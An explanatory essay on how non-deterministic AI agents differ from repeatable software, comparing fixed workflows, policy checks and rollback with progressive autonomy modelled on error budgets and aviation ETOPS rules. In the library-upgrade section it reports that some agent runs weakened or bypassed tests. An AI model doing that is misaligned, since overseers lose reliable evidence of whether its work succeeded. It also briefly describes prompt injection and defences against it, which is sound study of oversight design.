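# Determinism, trust and progressive autonomy for AI agents in engineering

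## What determinism gives engineers, and how AI agents differ

Most of the software that engineers work with is *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A payroll program that computes a certain tax from a salary on Monday will compute the same tax from that salary on Friday, and much of engineers' work relies on this consistency. An *AI agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a command line or a code editor, to reach a goal. Agents are *non-deterministic*, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. Companies now let agents edit code and operate live systems, so engineers used to repeatable software have to decide how much an agent may do without asking, and what would count as evidence that it can handle more.

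The variation begins with how a language model produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the surrounding software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and that token then influences the next draw. Engineers can switch off the random drawing by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but runs still differ because of how the hardware rounds and groups its calculations.

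*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes traditional software as deterministic and agents as non-deterministic. This contrast is slightly too simple, because ordinary programs also vary when two threads race each other or a network connection drops. But engineers regard that variation as a fault and try to remove it, whereas an agent's variation comes with the way it works.

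*Autonomy* is how much an agent may do without a person's approval, as distinct from capability, which is how much it can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A mediocre agent that runs unattended on a narrow, simple job has far more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before each action. Developers can set autonomy in steps, from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone, with an audit afterwards.

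How much autonomy to grant an agent is partly a question of trust. Trust is *calibrated* when reliance on a system matches its reliability, which covers how consistently and predictably it does its task and how limited the harm is when it fails. An engineer who merges an agent's changes unread when one in ten breaks something trusts it too much. Redoing by hand what the agent gets right 999 times in 1,000 shows too little trust, at least where mistakes do little harm.

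### The practices that rest on repeatability

Engineers can test code written by an agent as they would any other code. But they can't count on the agent to write the same code, or take the same actions, if they ask again, and this causes problems for several standard practices.

Determinism helps engineers trace a test failure to its cause. A unit test calls a small piece of code with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected answer, and a continuous integration service runs a project's tests whenever someone submits a change. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, name determinism as a key assumption behind regression testing, meaning that a test should either always pass or always fail if nobody has changed the code or the configuration. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, engineers can therefore infer that something changed and suspect the latest submission.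 They can't make that inference when testing an agent, because the result can change when nothing else has.

Huo and colleagues point out that several responses to one query may be acceptable, so a test that compares against a single stored answer will reject good responses. *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents* (2025), a practitioner's post, proposes measuring how often the agent succeeds and suggests that 45 times out of 50, with good quality scores, can be enough for production. An ordinary test gate would block a change with that record. Whether 45 is enough surely depends on what happened in the other five runs.

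Nondeterminism also makes debugging harder. Engineers usually debug by replaying the failing input, watching the program fail, changing one thing, and running it again. Suppose an agent fails at some task in one run out of ten. If it passes after an attempted fix, that is weak evidence that the fix worked, because it would have passed nine times in ten anyway. The engineer would need 29 clean runs in a row before the chance of an unfixed agent doing as well fell below 5%. Huo and colleagues recommend recording the agent's *trajectory*, the full sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and observations. This lets an engineer read what happened, but they find that current testing frameworks give limited support for rerunning it faithfully.

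Root-cause analysis, the search after an outage for the earliest thing that went wrong, also relies on replay, because engineers confirm a suspected cause by removing it and checking whether the failure goes away. Agents add a second difficulty. A conventional program often throws an error near the point of failure, but an agent can make a bad decision at step 7 that nobody can see until step 50, after many later decisions have been based on it. According to Huo and colleagues, even the best models are only modestly accurate at identifying the step that caused the failure.

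A build turns source code into a runnable program. In a *reproducible build*, anybody with the same source, tools and settings gets the same file, byte for byte, so outsiders can rebuild a program and check that nobody tampered with the published copy. But a team that asks an agent for the same feature twice will probably get different source code. The team therefore can't confirm where the code came from by regenerating it, and can't save only the request in place of the code.

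Code review, where a second engineer reads a change before it goes in, is still possible with agents but takes more work. When a team reviews a script, one reading covers every future run. An agent's instructions and tool settings don't fix what it will do, so reviewing them covers little of its behavior, and the reviewer must also read each result.

The same problem has higher stakes in change control, where engineers write down the steps for altering a live system, rehearse them on a copy, get approval, and then carry out the same steps on the live system. An agent that rehearsed well may take different steps on the live system. Unless someone first saves the agent's steps as a fixed script, the approver has approved a goal rather than a procedure.

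### Flaky tests

Engineers met non-determinism long before language models, and their name for it in testing isn't a compliment. A *flaky test* is one that both passes and fails on unchanged code. The best-known figures are by now history: Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests had some flakiness. When a test went from passing to failing, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time. (A later post from Google counted around 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a given week, out of 4.2 million. That is about 1.5% of tests, but over one week, so it doesn't show that the 16% had fallen.)

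At a rate of 1.5%, Micco expected an average project of 1,000 tests to produce about 15 failures that didn't necessarily indicate a fault. All the tests had to pass before release, so somebody had to investigate each failure. Micco says people quite commonly ignored real failures in flaky tests because false alarms were so frequent. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) describes the same loss of trust among developers. In a reply to a reader of the 2016 post, Google (2016) said that "a test that fails reliably is far better than a test that is flaky".

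Google treated flaky tests as a defect to manage. Engineers could rerun failing tests, or mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. A real breakage in a 15-minute test then took 45 minutes to show up. Another tool removed the flakiest tests from the critical path and filed bugs for them, though this could hide a real fault in the product. New flaky tests appeared about as fast as engineers fixed old ones.

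### One library upgrade, by script and by agent

Updating a software library is a small maintenance job that shows where an agent can take different paths. Software projects depend on libraries that other people write, and when a library changes, the code that uses it may break. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) describes how bots such as Dependabot and Renovate already handle the mechanical part of an update. They propose changes that raise version numbers and regenerate the files that pin exact versions, but they leave the repair of broken code to somebody else.

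*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Dependabot proposed moving the js-wacz project from version 8.1.0 of the file-matching library glob to version 10.3.3. The project's code called a function as `glob.sync`, but the new version named it `globSync` and required a different import. A human contributor changed the import and the call, and made the same change in a test file.

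Suppose a team writes a script for the whole job. It sets the new version number, swaps the old import line for the new one, replaces each `glob.sync(` with `globSync(`, and runs the tests. Every run on the same starting code makes the same edits. It also makes the same mistakes. If one file imports the library under another name, the script misses that file every time, and an engineer who notices can fix the script permanently. Repeatable edits can still be wrong. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the existing checks and then failed in front of users.

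An agent given the same job in a sentence ("upgrade glob to 10.3.3 and fix whatever breaks") has choices from the start. It may run the tests first, read the library's source, or look for migration notes. It may search the whole project for uses of the old call or stop after fixing the first error it meets. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks ten times with the same prompt on the same code and found "wildly different footprints". The amount of reasoning and the number of files the agent read were among the things that varied most.

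A library update can leave an agent with several possible fixes. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java project that created a PDF-making object by calling a method with no arguments. The new version of the library removed that method and offered four replacements, which took a configuration object, a file, an address, or an address plus a stream of data. An agent has to pick one, and it may pick a different one the next time it runs.

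Larger upgrades create more chances to diverge. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 95 upgrades. The developers' own repairs touched a median of 10 files in 21 separate places, and in 57 of the upgrades the repair needed a name that appeared nowhere in the project's existing code.

Agents do go wrong at these forks. Luo and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 203 real upgrades, and the best, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, completed 100 of them. Of the 1,262 failed runs, 460 left the migration incomplete, 154 made no effective upgrade and 71 weakened or bypassed the tests; a run could have more than one label. They used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to settle disputes over these labels but didn't test it on the upgrades.

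### Why one passing run says little about the next

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave an agent the same small task twice, adding a method to the web framework Django, with temperature at zero. The two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then looked inside a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the code. The second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

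If a deterministic script passes a test once, it will pass again as long as the input and environment stay the same. An agent can pass once and fail the next time under the same conditions, so a single pass is weak evidence that it is reliable. An agent that fails four times in five still has a one in five chance of passing a single test.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how consistently AI agents pass the same tasks by running each set-up ten times on 500 programming tasks. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and only 15.5% on all five (pass^5). If it has just passed a task, the chance that it would pass the same task four more times in a row is about 45% (15.5 / 34.4). For an agent built on a stronger model, Devstral-2, the same calculation gives 77%. This doesn't show that stronger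 models are more consistent, because Devstral-2 with different agent software had the study's widest gap between results for one attempt and for five.

Newer models still produce different results on identical runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two sets of first attempts by the same coding model at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between identical runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings, and a comparison based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

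Even repeated passes can be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a scorer can give the same mark to quite different paths, so consistent scores may reflect the scorer's consistency rather than the agent's. For example, two upgrades of glob could both pass the tests even if only one fixed a file that the tests don't cover.

Variation between runs can also be useful. DeepSWE-preview improved from 34.4% to 52.9% when it could make more than one attempt, but this gain depends on having a way to recognise the good attempt. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka likewise found that discarding runs that broke the task's data rules and keeping the best of three reliably gave a better program, even though three runs were too few to show which agent was better.

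### Three views of what to do

In *It's All About Risk-Taking* (2025), a practitioner who introduces agents into large companies describes repeatedly hearing "We need deterministic systems." The practitioner argues that an agent only has to be trustworthy enough for its use, as with compilers, which some programmers once distrusted, and processors, which nobody can test exhaustively. Processors are a better comparison than compilers, which are normally deterministic and make mistakes that engineers can reproduce. With processors, engineers accept that they can't rule out faults, and they add layers of protection against them.

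Engineers who accept that an agent's behavior varies still disagree about how to respond. Some would put agents inside deterministic software, where ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and accepts or rejects whatever the agent proposes. Others would gradually give an agent more autonomy on a given kind of task as good results accumulate, and take it away after failures. Still others think some limits on what an agent can access or damage should stay fixed, however good its record.

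## The case for keeping agents inside deterministic software

One argument for keeping agents inside deterministic software is that such software needs less checking than a language model. An engineer can read a rule such as "never take a router out of service unless its partner is healthy" in seconds, test it with a handful of cases, and show an auditor a log of every time it ran. Those checks stay valid until somebody edits the rule, whereas engineers have to trust a language model again at every call. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same input would keep receiving inputs that nobody had tested.

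This matters more as the number of calls grows. *Auto* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts support tickets and works out the same routing decision from scratch thousands of times a day. If it is right 99.9% of the time, 10,000 tickets a day still produce about ten mistakes, and these may be completely different from one day to the next. A mistake in a fixed routing rule, like one in the library-upgrade script, only has to be corrected once.

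Some companies that run agents at scale hold a version of this view. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in Microsoft Azure's cloud network, and calls the random behavior of language models "fundamentally at odds with the determinism required for safety-critical operations". These agents still act on the live network, so this is a reason to surround the model with fixed checks rather than exclude it. Jayesh Govindarajan, who leads AI engineering at Salesforce, says that agents need a "deterministic backbone" of data, business logic, workflows and guardrails. *Trust layers and value layers in agentic engineering*, an engineer's post, assigns permissions, schedules, logging and rollback to predictable code, and gives the model tasks where variation is useful, namely drafting, summarizing and writing code.

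Accounts of Salesforce's position differ. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes a marketing executive who said the company had more confidence in the models a year earlier, and who blamed the models' randomness and failure to follow instructions. Holmes and McLaughlin first reported the story in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined*. Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that the company called this account an oversimplification. But Salesforce describes a product in which models interpret a request and deterministic logic carries out the critical actions.

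### Fixed workflows

*Minions*, a two-part post by Stripe engineers, defines a workflow as a fixed graph of steps, each of which does a narrow part of the job. Predefined connections determine which step runs next, whereas in an agent the model chooses the next step.

To build a workflow, a team lists the steps of a job, writes ordinary code for every step that has a definite right answer, and calls the model only for the others. In a shop that handles refund requests this way, code fetches the order, the model sorts the complaint into one of eight categories, code looks up the refund rule for that category, and the model drafts a reply. The model may pick the wrong category, but it can't skip the lookup or pay the refund twice. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes the same division, in which source code determines the order of steps, the branches and the choice of tools, and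 the model reasons freely inside each step.

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) calls it a category error to give looping, branching and sequencing to a probabilistic system, because those operations are only correct if they run exactly as specified. This seems too strong, since a model that lost its place once in 100,000 runs would be good enough for many jobs. But the arithmetic favors fixed code. If a job takes 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99^20). If code takes over 17 of the decisions, the figure rises to 97%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, which agents sometimes do.

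A team can also combine agents with deterministic code. Stripe lets its coding agents work freely on some parts of a task and uses fixed code to save changes, check style and run tests. Each run happens on an isolated machine with no access to the internet or to live systems, so a mistake can damage only that machine and the agent doesn't need to ask permission at every step. InfoQ (2026) reports that these agents propose over a thousand code changes a week and that people review all of them.

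### Checks between a proposal and an action

A *schema* defines the form that a model's output must take. An engineer lists the fields and each field's type and allowed values. Software then parses the output and either rejects it or prompts the model again if a field is missing or has the wrong type. A stricter method enforces the schema during generation by blocking any token that would violate it.

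Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give an example from health insurance in *Compiled AI*. A model reads a patient's notes and fills in four fields: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood sugar reading, a body mass index, and whether earlier treatment failed. If the blood sugar reading is implausible, code sends the case to a person. Otherwise, a fixed rule decides whether the insurer will pay for the drug. But suppose the notes mention a relative's diabetes and the model marks the patient as diabetic. The form is still valid, and the rule approves the claim. Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that schemas, which check the structure of the model's output, miss errors of meaning.

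A *policy check* sits between the agent's proposal and its execution. The agent has no direct access to the system. It requests a named action, and separate code, which holds the necessary credentials, carries it out only if it passes the check. Malik's system sorts actions by risk, from read-only to destructive, restricts each agent to certain devices, and limits how often it may act and how many devices it may affect at once. It also estimates the *blast radius*, the most damage one wrong action can do, by finding which services depend on the device and whether other equipment could take over. Anything above the limit goes to a person. The result depends only on the action and the state of the network, so a persuasive explanation from the model can't change it.

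For critical decisions, Malik also requires several independent model calls to agree. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If three calls have independent errors, a majority vote is wrong when at least two calls are wrong, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But calls to one model about one incident use the same evidence, and misleading evidence can make them all wrong. If half of the errors come from evidence that misleads every call, the majority is still wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more calls cannot reduce that below 5%.

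### Writing the program once

A team can also have the model write a program, which the team then checks and runs without the model. *Trust layers and value layers in agentic engineering* uses a spreadsheet as an example. If someone asks a model to compute 500 values and paste them in, they have to check all 500. If they ask for a formula instead, they only have to check the formula, because the spreadsheet applies it in the same way to every row.

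Trooskens and colleagues, five of whom work at the company XY.AI Labs, built such a system for office workflows. A person writes a specification, and the model writes 20 to 50 lines of business logic inside a template that engineers have already tested. The code then has to pass four stages:

1. a scan for security flaws;
2. a check of syntax and types;
3. a trial run in an isolated environment;
4. a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers.

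If the code fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. If it passes, it runs unchanged from then on.

This system completed 96% of 400 tasks that involved turning a request into the right function call. Writing the code used 9,600 tokens once, while asking the model directly used 552 tokens per transaction, so the two methods had used the same number of tokens after about 17 transactions (9,600 / 552). After 1,000 transactions, the direct method had used 57 times as many. All 16 failures were found before deployment, and the workflows that passed ran without error. This was partly because the fourth stage had the right answers to compare against, whereas a working team would have only the test cases it thought of.

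*Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) argues that once people have validated generated code, any remaining error is an ordinary programming error that they can find and fix. Finding it may take some work. The code in Trooskens and colleagues' study scored 23.8 on cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program, against 8 for human code, and their security scan missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable samples. Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, add that when developers build software by chatting with a model, the reasoning behind a change stays in the chat log, so the reviewer sees only the code.

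*PlanCompiler* (2026) narrows the model's job further, to a single call that arranges ready-made steps into a structured plan. Fixed checks validate the plan, and software turns it into a program that runs with no further model calls. Repeating the request may produce a different valid plan, so the process is repeatable only after the team has settled on one.

Writing the program first also protects against *prompt injection*, in which a web page or document contains instructions that a model follows. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) proposes that the model finish its program before it sees any untrusted page. Text on a page can then change the data the program handles but can't add an action. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested one such system, Baya, and found that in 616 of 627 runs no website content reached a model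 while the program was running. When Baya's programs call a model, it has no tools and can only return a value.

### Snapshots and rollback

These checks all run before an action, and some bad actions will get past them. Malik's system therefore saves a copy of a device's configuration before changing it, makes the change, runs health checks and monitors the device for a set period. If a check fails or the network's health drops below a threshold, software restores the saved copy without waiting for a person.

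Rollback is a useful complement to rules because it can undo mistakes that nobody predicted. But the damage must show up in the measurements, and the action must be reversible. Restoring a router's settings won't reconnect the calls it dropped in the meantime, and restoring a snapshot can't unsend an email or make a leaked password secret again. Malik requires every action to be reversible, which presumably leaves some repairs to people.

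### A router change, check by check

Suppose two routers, R1 and R2, share the traffic between a data center and the outside world. Customers lose some of their data packets during the evening peak. R1 logged a burst of memory errors at about the same time, so the agent blames R1. It proposes to drain R1 at 3 a.m., moving all traffic to R2 until a technician can replace R1. The table shows this invented proposal going through checks like those Malik describes.

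| Check | Why it accepts the proposal | What it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The request names one listed action, one device and a measurable goal | A free-text request to "fix R1" |
| Agreement | Three separate model calls all blame R1 | A split in which one call blames R2 |
| Permission | Draining is a low-risk change, and R1 is among the agent's assigned devices | Erasing R1's configuration |
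| Redundancy | R2's status is healthy, and it has room for all the traffic | The same request while R2 is down for maintenance |
| Other work | No other change is under way at the site | The same request during an upgrade of nearby equipment |
| Snapshot | Software can save the current traffic routes and restore them | A change with no way back |
| Health check afterwards | Packet loss stays under 0.1% for 30 minutes | Rising packet loss, which triggers a rollback |

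Now suppose the diagnosis is wrong. R1's memory errors were harmless, and the real fault is a card in R2 that discards packets under heavy load without raising an alarm. At 3 a.m. traffic is light, so R2 handles it and the health check passes. When traffic rises in the morning, all of it goes through the faulty card, and customers are much worse off than before.

The proposal satisfied every rule because the rules test whether an action is allowed and recoverable, not whether R1 was the cause. This kind of error also happens in real networks. Malik reports that the Azure agents made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, and those repairs must have passed the checks too.

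A defender of fixed rules can reasonably reply that, after the outage, engineers can require the remaining router to pass a heavy-load test before anyone drains its partner, and that this rule will apply to every later proposal. A human engineer could also have misread the memory errors. But each new rule covers a mistake that somebody has already made or imagined, and engineers turn to agents partly to handle faults that no rule covers.

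### What narrow workflows give up

The main objection is that a narrow enough workflow removes the reason for using an agent. *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents* says that forcing an agent into a deterministic box "defeats the purpose of using one". In one of its examples, a user approves a research plan but asks for it to focus on the US market. A system that stores only "approved" or "not approved" loses that request. In another, a customer sets out to cancel a subscription but accepts a discount and stays, which a hard-coded cancellation process may not allow for. Salesforce also warns against overcontrol, which can leave agents apologizing that they can't answer.

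Fixed code can also break when its environment changes. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026), a follow-up on the Azure system, describes a repair procedure that stopped working because a firmware update changed the format of a command's output. The system switched to a version of the procedure that used a model to read the new format, and returned to fixed code after a series of clean runs.

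Trooskens and colleagues measured how much accuracy a purely deterministic program can lose on messy input. On 5,680 scanned invoices, pattern-matching rules extracted 20.3% of the key fields correctly, against 80.0% for a model. A fixed program that called the model only to extract the fields also reached 80.0%, and it read individual invoice lines more accurately than the model alone (80.4% against 74.5%). Accurate extraction therefore required the model, but letting it choose the next step did not improve accuracy on this task.

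People who favor keeping agents inside deterministic software usually argue that most tasks don't need a free-running agent, and evidence from current practice supports this. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use or in pilots, and 16 of them used predefined workflows. In their wider survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Only one of the 20 teams let an agent explore without constraints, and that agent ran in an isolated environment.

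Pan and colleagues found that teams deliberately gave up capability for control. These figures therefore partly reflect how far teams trusted their agents, and they don't quite establish that the tasks needed no more freedom. Data collection ended in November 2025, and models have improved since.

### Fixed workflows and free-running agents compared

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest direct comparison. It compares hand-built, fixed workflows for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning with agents that had the same model and tools but chose their own steps. The workflows averaged 0.64 on correctness and the agents 0.56. The workflows cost $0.70 per 100 cases, compared with $1.66 for the agents, and were cheaper on every task.

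The agents still scored higher on seven of the 19 tasks, including a simulated retail help desk where the job unfolds in conversation. The comparison also somewhat favored the workflows, because the researchers spent about six weeks designing and tuning them, while the agent in this comparison used a default prompt. Some of the workflows' advantage therefore comes from human knowledge of the task, which a team has to supply again for each new job. The researchers also used only one fairly old model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a stronger model might need less guidance.

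A model may be able to do some of that work. In a further test on eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise the workflows. These workflows averaged 0.76 with tools designed by another model, compared with 0.55 for the handmade versions. But on three tasks, the generated programs sometimes ran to hundreds of steps and did not use the tools provided. Most of them worked well on new cases, but a person would struggle to review them, and ease of review is much of the reason for preferring fixed code.

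In structural engineering, *StructureClaw* (2026) reports a larger gap. Across nine models and 50 design scenarios, 22.0% of attempts succeeded from start to finish in a generic mode and 82.9% with a full structured workflow. The share of scenarios that succeeded in all three trials rose from 14.0% to 67.3%, so the workflow also made results more consistent. The two modes differed in routing, guidance and validation, and the study can't separate the effects of each.

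Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared fixed and agent-run systems for looking up documents before answering a question. The agents were better at rewriting queries but worse at picking out the most relevant documents, and they cost up to 3.6 times as much. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 tasks with vague instructions and with precise ones. The agent passed more checkpoints with the precise instructions, at a similar cost, so better instructions alone may provide some of the benefit of structure.

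Malik's follow-up study comes closest to live operations. An agent investigates a new type of incident, and software turns the steps that worked into a reusable procedure. After at least ten successful runs, 90% of them using the same sequence of actions, fixed steps replace most of the agent's choices. After 50 more successes and a human review, the procedure runs without a model. Over eight months, the share of runs with no model rose from zero to about 45%, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70%. These are one company's own figures, and the study had no control group. About a quarter of runs still relied on an agent to direct the work, even in a network where many faults recur.

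## The case for letting agents earn autonomy in steps

When a team can't reduce a job to fixed steps, it has to decide how closely to supervise the agent that does it. Supporters of *progressive autonomy* would base that decision on the agent's record. They treat reliability as a rate that a team can measure, such as the share of an agent's changes that somebody has to correct. They give the agent more autonomy as the rate improves and less as it worsens. Differences between runs then matter much less, because a team can plan for an agent that goes wrong in one run out of 500.

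They also judge each *action class* (a group of similar actions, such as dependency updates) separately. Raising the agent's level for a class is a *promotion*, and lowering it is a *demotion*. Teams treat new engineers similarly. After a few weeks, a new engineer may merge small fixes alone but still need a second person's approval to change the billing database.

Giving an agent the same level of autonomy for every job would be wasteful, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose reviewing one of the agent's changes costs $15 of an engineer's time and catches 80% of mistakes. Review pays for itself if the agent's error rate, times 0.8, times the cost of a mistake, is more than $15. If a bad dependency update costs $500 to put right, the break-even error rate is 3.75% (15 / (0.8 × 500)), and a team could find out within a few months whether the agent's rate is lower. If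 a bad change to billing records costs $1 million, the break-even rate is about one in 53,000, and few teams will see enough changes to tell whether the agent's rate is below that. The same agent can therefore deserve autonomy for dependency updates and still need close supervision when it changes billing records.

GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends three stages. An agent first suggests actions for a person to carry out, then acts with a person's approval, and finally acts alone within limits while people handle the exceptions. Before each move to the next stage, the team should choose and write down the success rate it requires and over how many cases. Once the agent reaches that rate, GitLab says the team should regularly ask why the agent hasn't been given more autonomy. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the supervision, which seems reasonable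 for dependency updates but much less so for billing records.

### Error budgets

Site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, already tie permission to a measured failure rate. O'Reilly's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how Google runs its services, explains that beyond a certain point extra reliability is expensive and slows down new features. Users barely notice it, because their phones and mobile networks fail more often than the service does. The team therefore sets a target below 100%, and the gap is its *error budget*. Real Python's *error budget* gives the example of a service with a 99.9% target that receives a million requests, so 1,000 of them may fail. If 420 have failed, the team has 580 failures left.

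The error budget determines how freely engineers may change the service. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, releases go ahead as long as the service meets its target. If failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. According to a USENIX article (2015), developers and operations staff must negotiate matters such as how much testing a release needs, and agreeing on an objective number beforehand keeps the result from depending on who negotiates better. Under progressive autonomy, a team would settle arguments about agents in the same way, by choosing a threshold before it sees the results.

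Error budgets are a fairly loose precedent, though. They control the pace of all changes to a service rather than the authority of whoever makes them, and a team can regain its freedom to release partly by waiting. Google Cloud gives the example of an unexplained, hour-long 50% outage. If the cause is still unknown after a week, engineers pause feature releases until the outage drops out of the 30-day measurement window.

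### How twin-engine airliners earned their range

Aviation offers a closer precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest adequate airport, because if one engine stops, the airplane has to get there on the other. The basic limit is 60 minutes of flying on one engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts how the agency relaxed it. The FAA allowed some airlines 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977. It offered 120 minutes in 1985, as airlines sought to fly twin-engine airplanes from the United States to Europe, then 180 minutes in 1988, and 207 minutes for certain North Pacific flights in 2000. The 2007 rule allowed longer times, and PlaneFYI's *ETOPS Explained* lists ratings of up to 370 minutes.

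The main evidence is the *in-flight shutdown rate*, the number of engine shutdowns for every 1,000 hours that engines of that type have run. The FAA averages it over the last 12 months and across every airplane in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. The combination must also have built up 250,000 engine-hours of service, although the FAA may accept fewer if other evidence makes up for it. (CustomsMobile, which mirrors the regulations, still showed this requirement in September 2026.)

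The shutdown rates in the table come from the FAA's *Appendix K*, the part of its regulations that covers airplane approval. The last column is a separate estimate of the chance that the second engine stops during a diversion of the full permitted length. It is the shutdown rate multiplied by the hours flown on one engine, assuming that the engines fail independently.

| Permitted flying time to an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine on the way |
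|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 25,000 |

The permitted time doubles from the first row to the last, while the chance of losing the second engine falls by more than half. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01, a twin-engine airplane on eight-hour flights would have one shutdown about every 6,200 flights.

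Each airline also needs its own approval. Under the guidance in force before 2007, an airline normally had to fly the airplane for 12 months in a row before applying for 120 minutes, then for another 12 months at 120 minutes before applying for 180. The FAA could shorten these periods for an airline with equivalent experience.

The FAA also requires the manufacturer to list every engine shutdown and show that it has corrected the cause, unless nobody can find the cause, no correction is technically feasible, or the fleet already meets the stricter target. An airplane type with a shutdown rate of 0.05 gets its 120-minute approval only with a list of corrections that should bring the rate down to 0.02. The published promotion rules for AI agents have no comparable requirement. A team that follows them counts an agent's failures but doesn't have to explain them before promoting it.

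This program seems to have worked. Before it began in 1985, the FAA thought 0.02 was the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, and rates have since fallen to 0.01 or lower. Over the same period, extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from under 1,000 a month to over 1,000 a day. The FAA attributes the lower rates to design improvements and maintenance programs that manufacturers introduced to keep their fleets under the limit. But there was no comparison group, and engines might well have improved anyway.

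The airline rules also show why a small record is hard to judge. The FAA compares two fleets of twin-engine airplanes that each fly ten hours a day. A fleet of 100 airplanes logs 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying under a limit of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. A fleet of ten logs 73,000, so a single shutdown raises its rate to 0.014 and keeps it over the limit for a year. The FAA therefore doesn't revoke an airline's approval on the rate alone. The airline must investigate its shutdowns and report its corrections, and the FAA considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest that those corrections aren't enough. Agents face the same difficulty when a team divides their work into narrow classes, which makes each record more relevant to the next action but also smaller. If an agent handles ten actions a month in each of 40 classes, one mistake gives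 a class an error rate of 10% for that month.

A manufacturer can also qualify without a service record. In 1994, the FAA set special conditions under which the Boeing 777 could get 180 minutes at the same time as its basic certificate (Federal Register, 2003). Instead of service experience, the FAA's early-approval method requires a manufacturer to show that the new design avoids the faults of its earlier airplanes, to pass demanding ground and flight tests, and to report and fix problems as they appear. Current regulations also require it to take the engine apart after a long test and inspect the parts. A team could similarly argue that thorough testing should let a new agent start above the lowest level. But engineers can't inspect a language model in anything like the detail they can an engine, where they can see which part is wearing out.

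A low engine shutdown rate does not protect against some dangers, such as running out of fuel. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed without power because it took off with too little fuel, and in 2001 another did so after its crew failed to notice a leak. Lack of fuel stops both engines, so the table's assumption that they fail independently does not hold. The FAA responded with a fixed requirement for an alert while there is still enough fuel to divert. It also requires at least three independent sources of electrical power, however rarely the engines stop.

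### Five roles for the user

To promote an agent, a team needs levels to promote it through. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines them by what is left for the user to do. Applied to the glob upgrade, its five roles might look like this:

1. **Operator.** The engineer plans and carries out the upgrade. The agent looks up migration notes or completes a line of code when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The two share a plan and divide the work. The engineer might change the imports while the agent updates the tests, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
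3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does the upgrade, and stops to ask for advice, such as whether the project still has to support the old version. The engineer can request changes but may have no way to make them directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the engineer only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential, such as publishing a release.
5. **Observer.** The engineer can read the logs and press an emergency stop, and has no other control.

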